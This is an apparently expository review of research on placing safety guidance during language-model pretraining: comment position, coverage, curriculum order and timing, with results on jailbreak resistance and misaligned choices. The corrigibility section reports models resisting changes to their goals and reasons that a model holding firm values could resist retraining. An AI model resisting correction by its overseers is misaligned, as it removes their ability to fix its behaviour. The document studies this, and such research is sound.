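The objection about position seems strongest for the first tag in a passage. At a rate of 5%, a harmful passage of 200 tokens has about ten tags. Most of them follow some harmful text, so the model can learn to expect a tag after such text. A model that learned this perfectly would give the tag a probability of about 5% at each point in harmful text and close to zero elsewhere.

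That probability is a useful signal of harm, but it does not stop an answer. If the model always chooses the most likely token, a tag with a probability of 5% will almost never appear, and in the training documents the harmful text continues after the tag. SafeBeam instead uses the probability directly. In the version described in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), it develops ten possible continuations at once and discards the half in which a harmfulness tag is most likely to come next. A verdict at a fixed interval needs no such procedure, because the model has to choose between "Safe" and "Unsafe", and an end-of-text token follows "Unsafe".

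Li and colleagues found their model more resistant to attacks than SafeLM, but the two models differ in their training documents and post-training as well as in their tags. Isolating the effect of position would require inserting the same number of identical tags into the same documents, at random points in one version and directly after each harmful passage in the other.

### A random point or the end of the document

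Minder and colleagues also choose the positions of reflections at random, but each reflection responds to the text before it. They vary the position so that it does not become a cue. If every reflection came after, say, 500 tokens, the model might learn to comment only at that distance.

If the chance of an insertion rises steadily from zero over the first fifth of the document, about one reflection in nine falls in that fifth, and fewer than one in a hundred fall in the first twentieth. Half of all reflections fall in the last 45% of the document. The annotated documents average about 1,040 tokens, so a typical reflection follows 500 to 600 tokens of text, but some follow fewer than 100.

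The model cannot use a reflection to predict later text, so the reflection serves only as a judgment. This makes the effect of position easier to test. Moving a comment in an ordinary document changes both what it responds to and which later text it influences, while moving a reflection changes only what it responds to.

Minder and colleagues tested this at their smaller scale, 1.7 billion parameters. In one version, they placed each reflection at the end of its document instead of at a random point. The resulting model scored clearly lower on the constitution test, was marginally less resistant to attacks, and did slightly better on the moral dilemmas.

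The number of reflections was the same, so this is one of the few results that bear on schedule more than on amount. It doesn't fully isolate position, because the researchers generated new reflections for the new position, and their content may differ too. For example, a comment on the whole story of the uncle who wound back odometers might partly discuss his bees. The differences also fall within a narrow range. With random positions, the model scored 37% on the constitution test, against 26% for the untreated model and 25% for guessing. On the dilemmas, the five main models at this size all made risky choices in 63% to 67% of cases, so a slight improvement there means little.

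Placing reflections at the end may have scored lower because the model always has the full text to judge. Random placement sometimes makes it judge from only a few sentences, which is closer to the short scenarios in the constitution test. Another possible reason is that a comment in the middle can come soon after a questionable act, while one at the end may come hundreds of tokens later. Placing every reflection directly after the act it judges would help tell these explanations apart, because it would keep the comment close to the act without deliberately varying its position.

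### Comments where the text is hard to predict

A developer could also place comments where the text is hardest for the model to predict. In *REER-PT*, Que, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this with explanatory notes. They measured the difficulty of each sentence by its perplexity, which is the exponential of the model's average loss per token. Among the hardest sentences, they kept those that a reader could infer from the preceding text. This excluded sentences that were hard only because they introduced an arbitrary name or date.

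A language model then wrote several notes explaining how the earlier text led to each chosen sentence. The researchers revised the notes piece by piece and kept a note only if it made the following text easier to predict without giving it away. They aimed for one note per 1,000 tokens, placed just before the difficult sentence. The notes lowered the average perplexity of the text after the chosen points from 24.8 to 20.5.

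Que and colleagues trained two 680-million-parameter models, one with the notes and one without. The notes raised scores on 11 tests of knowledge and reasoning by 0.4 to 2.1 points and lowered scores on three coding tests by 1.8 to 2.7 points. They suggest that notes inside code disrupt its structure and lead the model to mix explanations into its programs. The best place for guidance may therefore depend partly on the kind of document. A reflection between two lines of a program could do similar damage unless the model cannot use it when predicting later text, as in Minder and colleagues' format.

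These results do not show that choosing difficult sentences was better than choosing at random, because no version had randomly placed notes. The model with notes also trained on about 4% more text in total, because the notes were typically 500 to 1,000 words long and expanded the annotated documents from 23 billion tokens to 42 billion.

The difficulty of predicting a passage is also a poor guide to whether it raises a moral question. The sentence in which the uncle winds back an odometer may be easy to predict in a story about a dishonest dealer, while a technical sentence about engines may be hard. For guidance, it would make more sense to measure how badly the model predicts the *judgment*. A developer could have a partly trained model label many passages, compare its labels with those of a stronger model, and put comments where they disagree. This would avoid putting most comments on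 passages that the model already judges correctly, but it would also concentrate any mistakes by the stronger model in the passages chosen.

### Whether predicting a comment counts as practice

A model comes closest to human retrieval practice when a comment counts towards the loss, but what it practises also depends on where the comment stands:

| Position of the comment | Counts towards the loss? | What the model practises |
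|---|---|---|
| Before the passage | No | Continuing from a comment |
| Before the passage | Yes | Guessing the comment in advance, then continuing from it |
| After the passage, with later text able to use it | Yes | Judging the passage, then continuing from the judgment |
| After the passage, with later text unable to use it | Yes | Judging the passage |
| After the passage, with later text unable to use it | No | Nothing |

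The last row follows from how training works. A comment affects the model's parameters only if the model has to predict it or can use it to predict later text. A reflection in the format of Minder and colleagues therefore has to count towards the loss to have any effect. A comment before a passage can have an effect whether or not it counts towards the loss.

Minder and colleagues tested three variants that kept the inserted text in the loss. One replaced the first-person reflections with third-person ones, and another used short summaries of the document. The third masked the documents that the classifier had flagged as harmful, so the model learned to write reflections on them without learning to predict the documents themselves. On the constitution test, all three performed close to the untreated model, which does little better than guessing at this size.

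The summaries show that practice in writing just any text about a passage is not enough. A model has to keep track of the uncle's story to summarize it, much as it does to comment on it, but a summary contains no norm. All three variants slightly improved resistance to attacks. Since that includes the summaries, at least some of the improvement probably comes from something other than norms, perhaps from practice in switching to a different kind of text after the special marker.

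The failure of third-person reflections is harder to interpret. The judgment "This is fraud, because the buyers pay for miles the car has already driven" is the same in either voice. But the assistant speaks in the first person in post-training, so a model might have learned the norm from third-person comments without connecting it to the assistant. Training a model on third-person reflections and then post-training it in the third person would test whether the voice itself matters or only the match between the two stages.

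The most surprising result was that masking the harmful documents removed most of the benefit, even though the model still had to produce every reflection with the whole preceding passage in context. Minder and colleagues also trained a model with the same documents masked and no reflections added. It scored 30%, so the mask alone does not seem to be harmful. Perhaps a model learns a judgment better when it also learns the kind of text that calls for it. But each variant was trained only once. With 678 questions, the choice of questions alone could move a score of 30% by about 3.5 points in either direction, and retraining could move it further.

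If the mask does weaken learning, it also affects the comparison of early and late guidance. The model that receives its reflections only in midtraining has already trained on the annotated documents, but all of them are masked when it trains on the reflections. It scored 28% at this size. Some of its disadvantage could come from learning the documents and the reflections at separate times rather than from receiving the reflections late.

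### Prediction with the right words in view

Training on a comment is easier than recalling it, because in training the model predicts each token from the preceding training text, even where it would have written something different. For example, the reflection on the uncle reads, "I think of the buyers, who each paid for miles the car had already driven. That is fraud." When the model predicts "fraud", the whole argument is already in its context.

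Suppose the model has a 10% chance of starting with the buyers, and a 90% chance of writing "fraud" once that argument is complete. During training, the text supplies the first step, so the model is trained on the second every time. On its own, it would complete both steps only 9% of the time. It might instead start with the uncle's knowledge of engines and end by praising his skill. Training on the reflection never trains it to recover from such a start.

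When a model trains on a comment, it predicts each token from the correct preceding text, whereas a student recalling a passage on a blank page has to continue from whatever they have written so far.

The model also has to retrieve different information to produce a reflection. The passage is still in context, so the model does not need to remember the story. It does need to recall the norm, because the constitution does not appear in the document, though the earlier words of the reflection provide generous hints.

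A one-word verdict gives the model fewer hints, because after the marker it must choose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" using only the document and any earlier verdicts. A reflection that gave its judgment before its reasons would have the same effect. The model would then practise deciding without help, but it would get less practice in reasoning its way to a decision. Minder and colleagues instead opened reflections with a detail from the text, so the model usually has some correct analysis in its context when it predicts an article number.

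Their test with missing citations comes closer to free recall, because the assistant had to write its own answer with only its own earlier words in view. They removed the citations of five articles from post-training, one article at a time. Across the five, the assistant gave the missing citation 21% as often as it did after full post-training, and it cited four of them at least sometimes. A model that had never trained on reflections never cited any of the five. The assistant could therefore recall unaided some of what it had learned by predicting reflections in pretraining, though much less reliably than after practice in its own role.

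### Corrections attached to false or harmful claims

The position of guidance matters especially when a document contains something a model should not learn. For example, a document might say, "The capital of Australia is Sydney. That is wrong. It is Canberra." When the model predicts "Sydney", the correction has not yet appeared, so training makes "Sydney" more likely after those words, just as it would without the correction. The correction teaches the model to object once someone has made the claim. It also links Australia's capital with Canberra, which may help when a user asks the question directly, but it cannot cancel the update on the false sentence.

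If a warning such as "This is a common mistake:" comes first, the model learns to predict "Sydney" after a warning. Some of that learning may carry over to text without a warning, because the model uses the same parameters for both. Korbak and colleagues trained a model on tagged text that included offensive sentences, and it rarely produced any after a "good" tag, which suggests that the separation can be strong. But that result is about a style of writing, which may be easier to confine to one context than a fact.

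Li and colleagues provide some evidence about warnings in MedSafetyWorld, where they could control everything the model read. They trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of text about drugs and their effects. In one version they removed every statement that started from a harmful effect and named a drug that causes it. In another they rewrote those statements to describe the effect as dangerous. They then tested whether the finished models would name such a drug for someone who wanted to cause harm:

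| Treatment of the harmful statements | Complied when the attacker supplied the first word | Complied after fine-tuning on a harmless task |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Removed, with safety verdicts added to the remaining text | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The warnings left the model more likely to comply than removal did, which suggests that it learned the dangerous facts along with the warnings. Even removal was not enough, because the model could work out a harmful answer from ordinary statements about side effects. The verdicts worked much better, but they also continued into post-training and let the model stop its own answers. The result therefore does not show that a verdict after a harmful statement prevents the model from learning that statement, especially since the version with verdicts contained no harmful statements.

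Repeating a correction beside every false claim should make the model better at objecting to the claim, but it doesn't reduce how often the model is trained to produce it. Suppose 20 documents make the same false claim. The model is trained to produce the claim 20 times whether five of the documents or all 20 include a correction. Correcting all 20 trains it on the correction 20 times instead of five, and shows it the true answer more often. Masking the claim from the loss would remove the training to produce it, but if the result with masked harmful documents holds up, masking might also weaken what the model learns from the correction.

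Minder and colleagues prepared material that could test this but did not run the experiment. Their training mix includes a small stream of documents, some of which describe fictional science, and the share of documents with reflections varies. An evaluation could ask a model to complete a statement from the fictional science, and separately ask whether the statement is true. If attached corrections mainly teach a model to object, a larger share of documents with reflections should improve its judgments of truth much more than its completions.

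## Which documents carry guidance, and in what order subjects come

Writing a reflection for every document is expensive, so a developer has to choose which documents get one. Harmful documents are the obvious choice. Minder and colleagues annotated those, along with a random sample of the documents their classifier had not flagged as harmful.

### Flagged documents, other documents or both

Minder and colleagues tested this choice on models with 1.7 billion parameters. The standard version had about ten million reflections, half on flagged documents and half on unflagged ones. One variant kept only the reflections on flagged documents, and another kept only those on unflagged documents. Both variants followed the constitution less well than the standard version and were easier to attack.

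In an earlier post about the project, Minder and colleagues worried that the first variant would teach a model to associate moral reasoning only with toxic text. This matters in practice because the marker that precedes each reflection also opens the assistant's turn in post-training, where nine in ten conversations are ordinary requests, such as questions about recipes. A model that had only written condemnations after the marker would be badly prepared for these requests.

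The refusal rates don't show this problem, since all the variants refused harmless requests at similar rates. Post-training included 270,000 ordinary conversations, which may have corrected any habit of condemning everything.

The result resembles the finding that people learn to tell categories apart better when examples are mixed. But in those experiments, people saw every category under both schedules and only the order changed, whereas each one-sided model had no reflections on one kind of document. A closer comparison would use two models with the same ten million reflections, and train one of them on all the flagged documents before any of the others. The human benefit also seems to come from comparing neighbouring examples, which a model can't do across separate documents. The similarity is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the same thing is happening in both cases.

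The one-sided models probably also had less guidance, about five million reflections instead of ten million, because Minder and colleagues describe each variant as changing one component of the recipe. Training on every reflection twice brought no benefit on the constitution test, but that may not mean the number of reflections hardly matters at this scale, since repeating a reflection adds less than writing a new one about a new document. A model with 2.5 million reflections on each side would be a fairer comparison.

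Breadth could also explain the result. Only one of the constitution's six domains is harm and safety. The others include honesty, relationships, and governance and power, and much of the text that raises these subjects is harmless. In one item of the constitution test, a healthy man of 25 has passed every screening to donate a kidney to a stranger, and his uneasy brother is helping with the paperwork. The right action is to fill in the forms. The wrong ones are to request another psychological evaluation, hold back the papers until the family has talked to him, or tell him only about donors who later fell ill. A harm classifier would be unlikely to flag a page about kidney donation, so if only flagged text carried reflections, the training data would rarely apply the article on autonomy to a case like this.

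Even under the standard recipe, an unflagged page has only about a 6% chance of getting a reflection. The random sample contains 27.6 billion of the 472 billion unflagged tokens, the same number as in the flagged documents.

### How much of the "harmful" text was harmful

The classifier flagged 4.7% of distinct documents, those with a score of 3 or more. Minder and colleagues then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, score samples of these documents again:

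| Classifier's score | Share of all documents | Result of the second scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (moderate) | 2.7% | 85% got a lower score |
| 4 (significant) | 1.0% | 98% got a lower score |
| 5 (severe) | 1.0% | 2.7% confirmed as severe, 61% benign |

By these figures, at least three fifths of the flagged documents belonged below the threshold, even if every document with a score of 4 belonged above it. Typical mistakes included domain ownership records, lists of keywords about piracy, search-engine spam, safety data sheets and source code.

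Part of the problem is that harmful documents are rare. Suppose one document in 200 is harmful, and a classifier catches 70% of the harmful documents but also flags 4% of the harmless ones. It then flags 0.35% of all documents correctly and 3.98% wrongly, so only about 8% of its flags are right.

The classifier that Minder and colleagues used is also fairly weak. Li and colleagues compared it with Qwen3Guard, the small classifier that generates their verdicts, on model responses from several safety benchmarks. Minder and colleagues' classifier correctly labeled 70.2% of the unsafe responses and 87.5% of the safe ones, while Qwen3Guard correctly labeled 91.3% and 96.4%.

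Minder and colleagues deliberately accepted the false alarms, because a harmless document that gets flagged only receives an unneeded reflection, while a harmful document that gets missed may receive none. They don't know how many harmful documents the classifier missed, because they only rechecked the ones it had flagged.

Because of the false alarms, the "harmful only" model in the coverage test trained on reflections about a great deal of harmless text. If 30% of flagged documents and 2% of the others deserve an objection, then objections would make up 30% of the reflections for the "harmful only" model, 16% for the standard model and 2% for the model trained without flagged documents. On these assumptions, the "harmful only" model had plenty of practice in telling objectionable text from harmless text, but it still did worse than the standard model. This suggests that breadth or amount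 explains the difference, at least for this variant.

A better classifier could also make the sample of ordinary documents more important. With few false alarms, nearly every reflection on a flagged document would be an objection, so reflections that don't object would have to come from other documents.

### Harm assembled from harmless statements

In their earlier post, Minder and colleagues reported that removing flagged documents from training did not make a model safer. A reader suggested that the filter might be missing a lot of harmful text, and the researchers agreed that it was far from perfect. Li and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by using MedSafetyWorld, their artificial world of drugs and effects. They wrote every statement in it, so they knew which ones were harmful.

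They made up names for drugs and health outcomes by combining medical-sounding parts of words. They then linked each drug, and some pairs of drugs, to outcomes at random, and marked some of the outcomes as unsafe. A statement in the training text can run in either direction:

| Direction | Safe outcome | Unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| From drug to outcome | Drug A lowers blood pressure | Drug B leads to heart failure |
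| From outcome to drug | To lower blood pressure, drug A works | Heart failure can come from drug B |

Only the statement in the bottom right counts as harmful, because it answers someone who wants to cause heart failure. The statement above it contains the same fact, but as a warning that patients and doctors need.

Even with every harmful statement removed, the model named a harmful drug in 31% of cases when the attacker supplied the first word of its answer, and in 43% after fine-tuning on questions about which drugs produce *safe* outcomes.

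The model had reversed the side-effect statements, which it could learn to do from the statements about safe outcomes and practise during fine-tuning. Even a perfectly accurate filter cannot prevent this if it judges one document at a time, because neither kind of statement is harmful by itself.

A developer could also remove side effects from the training data. That brought both attack rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%. Some of this drop is expected because the test includes questions about side effects, which the model had no chance to learn. If those questions made up a third of the test and the model got them all wrong, its accuracy would fall to about 49% with no change on the other questions. So the drop probably reflects missing knowledge of side effects more than weaker general ability. That is still a serious loss in a medical assistant,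 which should be able to warn someone that two drugs are dangerous together.

Adding verdicts to the text that remained after the first, narrower removal lowered the two attack rates to 8% and 2%, and accuracy was 75%. Because this recipe also puts verdicts in post-training, Li and colleagues trained another model with verdicts only in post-training. The table shows how often each model complied when the attacker supplied the start of its answer. In the harder version of the world, each drug causes a bodily change, and two changes together cause the outcome.

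| World | Opening the attacker supplied | Verdicts in post-training only | Verdicts in pretraining too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug causes outcome directly | "Safe" | 44.2% | 7.6% |
| Drug causes outcome directly | "The" | 25.6% | 3.6% |
| Two drugs, through bodily changes | "Safe" | 64.2% | 16.8% |
| Two drugs, through bodily changes | "The" | 2.2% | 0.4% |

This is the most direct evidence that guidance on harmless text can help, but it is less clear what the model learned from that guidance. Under the rules of this world, nothing in the pretraining text was harmful, so the correct verdict would always be "Safe", and a model can't learn to recognize harm from a verdict that never changes. It could still learn to judge each passage as it goes, and post-training then supplies the missing examples of "Unsafe".

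The comparison is between some verdicts and none, so it shows the effect of adding guidance but not how many harmless documents need to include it. The models were also tiny, and warnings are much easier to distinguish from harmful answers in MedSafetyWorld than on the web.

### Ordering documents from easy to hard

After choosing which documents carry guidance, a developer can still order them in many ways. Training on easier examples before harder ones is called curriculum learning. Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues gave the idea its modern form in a 2009 paper. In one experiment, a network learned to recognize triangles, ellipses and rectangles. It did better on new images if it had first trained on the simplest versions of these shapes, such as circles and squares.

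Later results were less encouraging. In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021), Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur trained thousands of image classifiers with examples in easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random order. On standard datasets, random order did about as well as the other two. Easy-to-hard order helped when training time was short or many labels were wrong.

Both conditions could matter for guidance. A language model usually trains on each document only once, which counts as short training here, and a corpus of machine-written comments contains mistakes. But the experiments used images, and the comments that are easiest to predict are not necessarily the most accurate.

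Results for language models look similar. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues trained more than 200 models using six measures of difficulty. In one experiment, they sorted 10 billion tokens strictly from easy to hard and trained a half-billion-parameter model on each ordering. Most orderings helped early in training, but those models finished level with, or only slightly ahead of, a model trained on randomly ordered data. When they ranked text by how hard it was to predict, the model improved quickly and then got worse. They suspect that the text at the end of that ordering was noisy as well as difficult.

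*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers an explanation for such modest effects. Models trained on the same data in different orders went through similar phases of learning, and the order mainly changed which documents they encountered in each phase. The paper also cautions that its results show the effects of an ordering, not of difficulty alone. Sorting by difficulty can also sort by subject. If simple text comes first, children's stories will tend to come before court judgments, and comments on kindness may come before comments on the abuse of power.

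### The learning rate can cancel the benefit of a good order

Developers can also sort documents by quality and train on the best ones last, when there is little training left to make the model forget them. But the learning rate usually falls towards the end of training, and the change each document makes to the model shrinks roughly in proportion.

In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text. With a constant learning rate, ordering the documents from lowest to highest quality clearly beat shuffling them. The advantage shrank when the learning rate fell near the end of training, and shrank further when the fall was longer or deeper. Their usual schedule lowered the learning rate to one three-hundredth of its peak.

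Letting the learning rate fall only to about a third of its peak and averaging the parameters of several late versions of the model restored the benefit. Averaging reduces random variation much as a falling learning rate does. Together, the two changes raised average benchmark scores by 1.64 percentage points over shuffled data with a normal schedule. Both setups used the same documents, and so the same amount of good text, but different training methods.

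*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar interaction. Its developers raised the share of carefully selected data in the last tenth of training under two learning-rate schedules. The extra data helped when the learning rate stayed at its peak until that point and then fell, but slightly hurt when the rate had been falling gradually along a cosine curve. Both schedules ended at a tenth of the peak, but the cosine schedule had already fallen to about 12% of the peak when the share of selected data rose. The developers suggest that this rate was too low for the model to adapt to the change. The experiment changes how much selected data the model gets as well as the order.

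High-quality data sometimes works best before the end of training. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025), Shane Bergsma, Nolan Dey and Joel Hestness measured a finished model's loss on each part of its training data, in training order. A low loss shows that the model has kept a lot from that part. With a learning rate that drops in steps, the lowest point can come well before the end. They then trained several models, placing the same high-quality data in a different tenth of each run, and the best position was where the loss curve had been lowest.

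### One norm at a time, or all of them mixed

None of these experiments sorted documents by norm. Neither Minder and colleagues nor Li and colleagues compared teaching one norm at a time with mixing the norms, so we can only infer the effect of grouping guidance by norm from other evidence.

That evidence mostly favours mixing. A network that trains on one task after another tends to overwrite what it learned from the earlier ones, though people sometimes learn a simple rule better in blocks. Training on one norm may help preserve a related one, since honesty towards customers and honesty towards patients have much in common. Overwriting is a greater risk where norms conflict. A long block on preventing harm followed by a long block on autonomy could first teach the model to intervene in the kidney donor's decision, and then to leave almost everyone alone. Mixed training would force it to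 use the details of the case to decide which norm matters more.

Blocks would also let the model predict which article a comment cites without using the passage. If all 35 articles are equally common and appear in random order, a model that ignores the passage has an average loss of about 3.6 in predicting the article. In a block on a single article, it can reduce that loss to nearly zero by repeating the same number.

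The learning rate would also differ between blocks. Suppose the constitution were divided into ten groups of articles, each taking up a tenth of the longest run by Minder and colleagues. Because the learning rate rises at the start of that run and falls at the end, its total over a block would be about 94% of normal for the first group and 50% for the last. The last group would benefit from being the most recent, but each comment in it would change the model less. A developer who compared the norms afterwards could easily mistake these effects for differences in how hard the norms are to learn. Shuffling avoids this because it spreads every norm over the whole run.

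Going through the norms several times in shorter blocks would be a compromise. Luo and colleagues tried something similar by splitting the data into three stages and sorting the documents by quality within each stage. With a cosine learning rate, this worked better than sorting everything once but worse than shuffling. If the same holds for norms, shorter blocks would reduce the harm but have no advantage over a full mix.

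A developer could still arrange cases from simple to difficult, as Aydin and colleagues proposed, while mixing the norms at every stage. An early tenth of the run might contain clear cases of fraud, cruelty and broken promises, and a late tenth might contain cases where honesty conflicts with kindness. The results on ordinary text suggest the gain from this ordering would be small by the end of training, and even smaller if the hardest cases came when the learning rate was close to zero.

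## Early, late or throughout training

A developer has to decide when in the training run guidance starts and stops. Researchers have mostly compared guidance that runs throughout pretraining with guidance that begins later. None of the experiments below gives a model guidance text at the start and then withdraws it for the rest of pretraining, so "early" guidance in this literature means guidance that starts early and continues.

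### The same reflections at different times

Minder and colleagues compared the timing of reflections by training one model with them throughout pretraining, one with them only in midtraining, one with them in both periods, and one without them. They ran the comparison at two sizes and gave every model the same post-training. The table shows, in percentage points, how far the model with reflections throughout pretraining led the model with reflections only in midtraining.

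| Test | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution test, all questions | 9 | About the same |
| Constitution test, hardest questions | 7 | 14 |
| Moral dilemmas (fewer risky choices) | 4 | 19 |
| Resistance to attacks | Level or slightly behind | Level or slightly behind |

At the larger size, reflections added late in training did not improve performance on the moral dilemmas. They also made little difference on the constitution test, where the model with reflections throughout training scored 66.7% and the untreated model scored 55.2%.

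The evidence for growth with scale comes from only two model sizes, with one training run per model. The margins of error account for the choice of questions but not for random variation between runs. A 19-point lead is probably too large to be chance, but the smaller leads are less certain. On the hardest questions at the smaller size, the model with reflections throughout scored 35%, while all the others scored between 27% and 29%, including the one that had reflections throughout and then again in midtraining. If an early start explained the 35%, that model should have done well too.

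The larger models also differed in which values they favoured. Minder and colleagues ranked 16 values by how often each won in the dilemmas. Both models with early reflections put truthfulness and justice first, while the others put learning and creativity first. Another language model read the constitution and judged which values it favours, which gave an order for 80 pairs of values. The two models with early reflections matched that order on 75% and 65% of the pairs, and the others on 28% to 32%, where chance would give 50%. With only 16 values, no single model differs significantly from chance.

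Most of the benefit appeared only after post-training. At the end of pretraining, the 3-billion-parameter model with reflections throughout scored 52.1% on the constitution test and the untreated model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Post-training widened the gap to 11.5 points on that test and from 2.8 to 18.2 points on the dilemmas. Minder and colleagues attribute this to persona binding, discussed in the next section. A developer who tested only the pretrained model might have dropped the reflections as useless.

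Before post-training, the late reflections lowered the third model's share of risky choices from 67.1% to 56.9%. The same midtraining stage had little effect on the model that had never trained on reflections before. The learning rate and number of steps were the same for both models, so they can't explain the difference. Perhaps early reflections build something that late ones can strengthen. But the third model also trained on every reflection twice, and two exposures might work better than one regardless of timing.

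Resistance to attacks followed a different pattern. All the models with reflections resisted attacks better than the untreated model, and the two with reflections in midtraining did best. This difference depends on a few of the eight attacks tested. Averaged over the five main models, two attacks succeeded on fewer than 1% of prompts, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The strongest attack, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded on 45%.

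### The exception of corrigibility

One category of the dilemmas covers failures of corrigibility, in which the AI actively resists attempts by the people responsible for it to change its behaviour or goals. The untreated model made the fewest risky choices in this category. The models with early reflections had their largest advantages on deception, power-seeking, privacy and gaming of targets.

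The constitution has no article on accepting correction, so the reflections gave no direct guidance on it. They may also have made the model less willing to accept correction. If a company wanted to retrain its assistant to be less frank with customers, a model that had learned to put truthfulness first would have a reason to resist that a model with no firm values would lack. If this is the explanation, guidance that works better on honesty could make corrigibility worse unless the constitution covers both.

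This result is less certain than the overall one because each category contains 61 to 586 dilemmas. Still, an average over all categories would have hidden this failure.

### What the timing comparison holds fixed

Minder and colleagues matched the documents, the reflections, the tokens that count towards the loss, and the post-training. Moving the reflections to the end still changed several other things at the larger size:

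| | Reflections throughout | Reflections only in midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that include reflections | 254,313 | 72,895 |
| Average reflections per step | About 200 | About 700 |
| Average learning rate, relative to its peak | 94% | 50% |
| Length of the final stage | 25,431 steps | 72,895 steps |
| Loss on an annotated document | Document and reflection together | Document first, reflection much later |

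The final stage is longer because each annotated document takes up its own window, however short it is. The stage also appears to include ordinary text. At 960 windows per step, it holds about 70 million windows, close to the total of the 51.4 million annotated documents and the 20 million windows of ordinary text in the stage it replaced.

These differences do not all favour the same model. The lower learning rate makes each late reflection change the parameters less, but computing the loss on reflections alone has the opposite effect. Only about 53 tokens in an annotated window count towards the loss, so each batch has fewer counted tokens. If the loss averages over every counted token in a batch, a token in a late reflection has about three times the weight it would have if the reflections were spread through the run.

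The late model also learns to write a reflection long after it learned to predict the document. The test with masked harmful documents suggested that this separation may weaken what the model learns, regardless of timing.

The third model went through the same long final stage and still did well on the dilemmas after post-training, so that stage does not erase what a model learned from early reflections. The late model's poor result must come from the absence of earlier reflections, or from late reflections having little effect in this format.

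### A claim that changed between the first report and the paper

In a post about models with 1.7 billion parameters, Minder and colleagues first claimed that reflections throughout pretraining made models more resistant to attacks than late reflections did. The model with reflections throughout had an average attack success rate of 1.7% across five tests.

A reader asked for error bars and whether the difference was statistically significant. The reader also noticed that most of the difference came from one attack, which rewords harmful requests persuasively. It never succeeded against the untreated model or the model with reflections throughout, but it succeeded about 6% of the time against the late model. The later paper uses 50 prompts for this attack. If the post did too, 6% is three prompts.

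The team added error bars and accepted that some overlapped. They still thought the signal was clear, and pointed to each model's worst result across the tests, because a model with one weak point is not really safe. The reader replied that the late model's worst result was the same 6%. The team agreed, called the tests "quite saturated", and said they were looking for better ones.

The full paper used eight tests and a stricter count, and the late model matched or beat the model with reflections throughout training. These results did not support the first claim about timing. The case for starting early now rests on the constitution test and the dilemmas, which were not in the post.

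### Documents about how AI systems behave

Other researchers have found that text added late in training can be very effective. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on documents about AI systems in difficult situations. These were complete articles, stories and textbook chapters rather than comments on other documents, so they are related to guidance text but not the same thing.

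Each test question offers two actions, one of which would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or pursue some other goal of its own. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. For each of 2,671 such questions, Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and acts well. They held out another 1,503 questions and wrote no documents for them.

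| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% documents on badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% documents on well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% shows the effect of adding this text, but not whether timing matters. To test timing, Tice and colleagues trained more models. The model in the table had 5.5 billion tokens about well-behaved AI, spread over all of pretraining and midtraining. A second had 0.5 billion tokens only in midtraining, the last 9% of training. A third had the same 0.5 billion tokens in a short extra stage after midtraining, mixed one to one with replayed text.

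Before post-training, the later the documents came, the more they changed the model's choices. The two late models trained on the same documents, so the difference between them is evidence about the effect of schedule when the amount is fixed. That difference could reflect density as well as timing, because the documents made up half of the text in the extra stage but only 1% in midtraining.

After post-training, the order was less clear. The model trained with documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model with the extra stage. A two-point gap between single runs is weak evidence for starting early, especially since the model that started early was also trained on about ten times as many documents. A developer with an existing model could get most of the benefit from the short stage without repeating pretraining.

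When documents about badly behaved AI appeared throughout training, the post-trained model made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary web text. But the same kind of documents increased misaligned choices when they came late in training, and the increase lasted through post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that long exposure to bad behaviour gives a model a clearer representation of it, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress.

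Late text did much better here than in the dilemmas of Minder and colleagues. One possible reason is that the documents of Tice and colleagues show an AI making the kind of choice that the test measures. Most reflections instead comment on human affairs, so the model has to apply the norm to an AI making its own decision. Late training might be enough for a model to learn from direct examples but too little for it to make that transfer.

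### Starting safety data after a delay

Minder and colleagues cite *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* as evidence that earlier interventions produce more robust models. The paper's February 2026 version reports a more mixed result.

In that experiment, each model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. The safety data consisted of harmful documents rewritten to explain the danger, conversations in which an assistant refuses, and, in some runs, the harmfulness tags from SafeLM. Models started training on all of this data at the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until then, they trained only on text a filter had rated safe.

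With ordinary sampling of answers, the models whose safety data started 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest, both before and after instruction training. After further training on school mathematics, the 20% start did best. The pretrained model that never had safety data was the least safe.

Models trained with harmfulness tags from the start usually did best with SafeBeam, which discards continuations likely to lead to a harmfulness tag. SafeBeam depends on accurate tag probabilities, and these models had the most practice predicting tags. But models that began training with tags later resisted GCG attacks better, even with SafeBeam.

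The amount of safety data varied with the starting point. If the data came at an even rate, starting 20% of the way through training cut the amount by a fifth, and starting at 60% cut it by three fifths. But the safest models under ordinary sampling had less safety data than the model that had it from the beginning, so a larger amount cannot explain their advantage. In most comparisons of early and late guidance, the early model has more material and also does better, so either the timing or the amount could explain the result.

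Starting the rewritten documents later also delayed the model's exposure to harmful subjects, because the filtered text before them mostly didn't cover those subjects. The researchers suggest that a model first needs to learn ordinary language and facts, and that safety data before then may teach shallow rules. Their results fit this explanation, but the benefit could also have come from introducing harmful subjects later.

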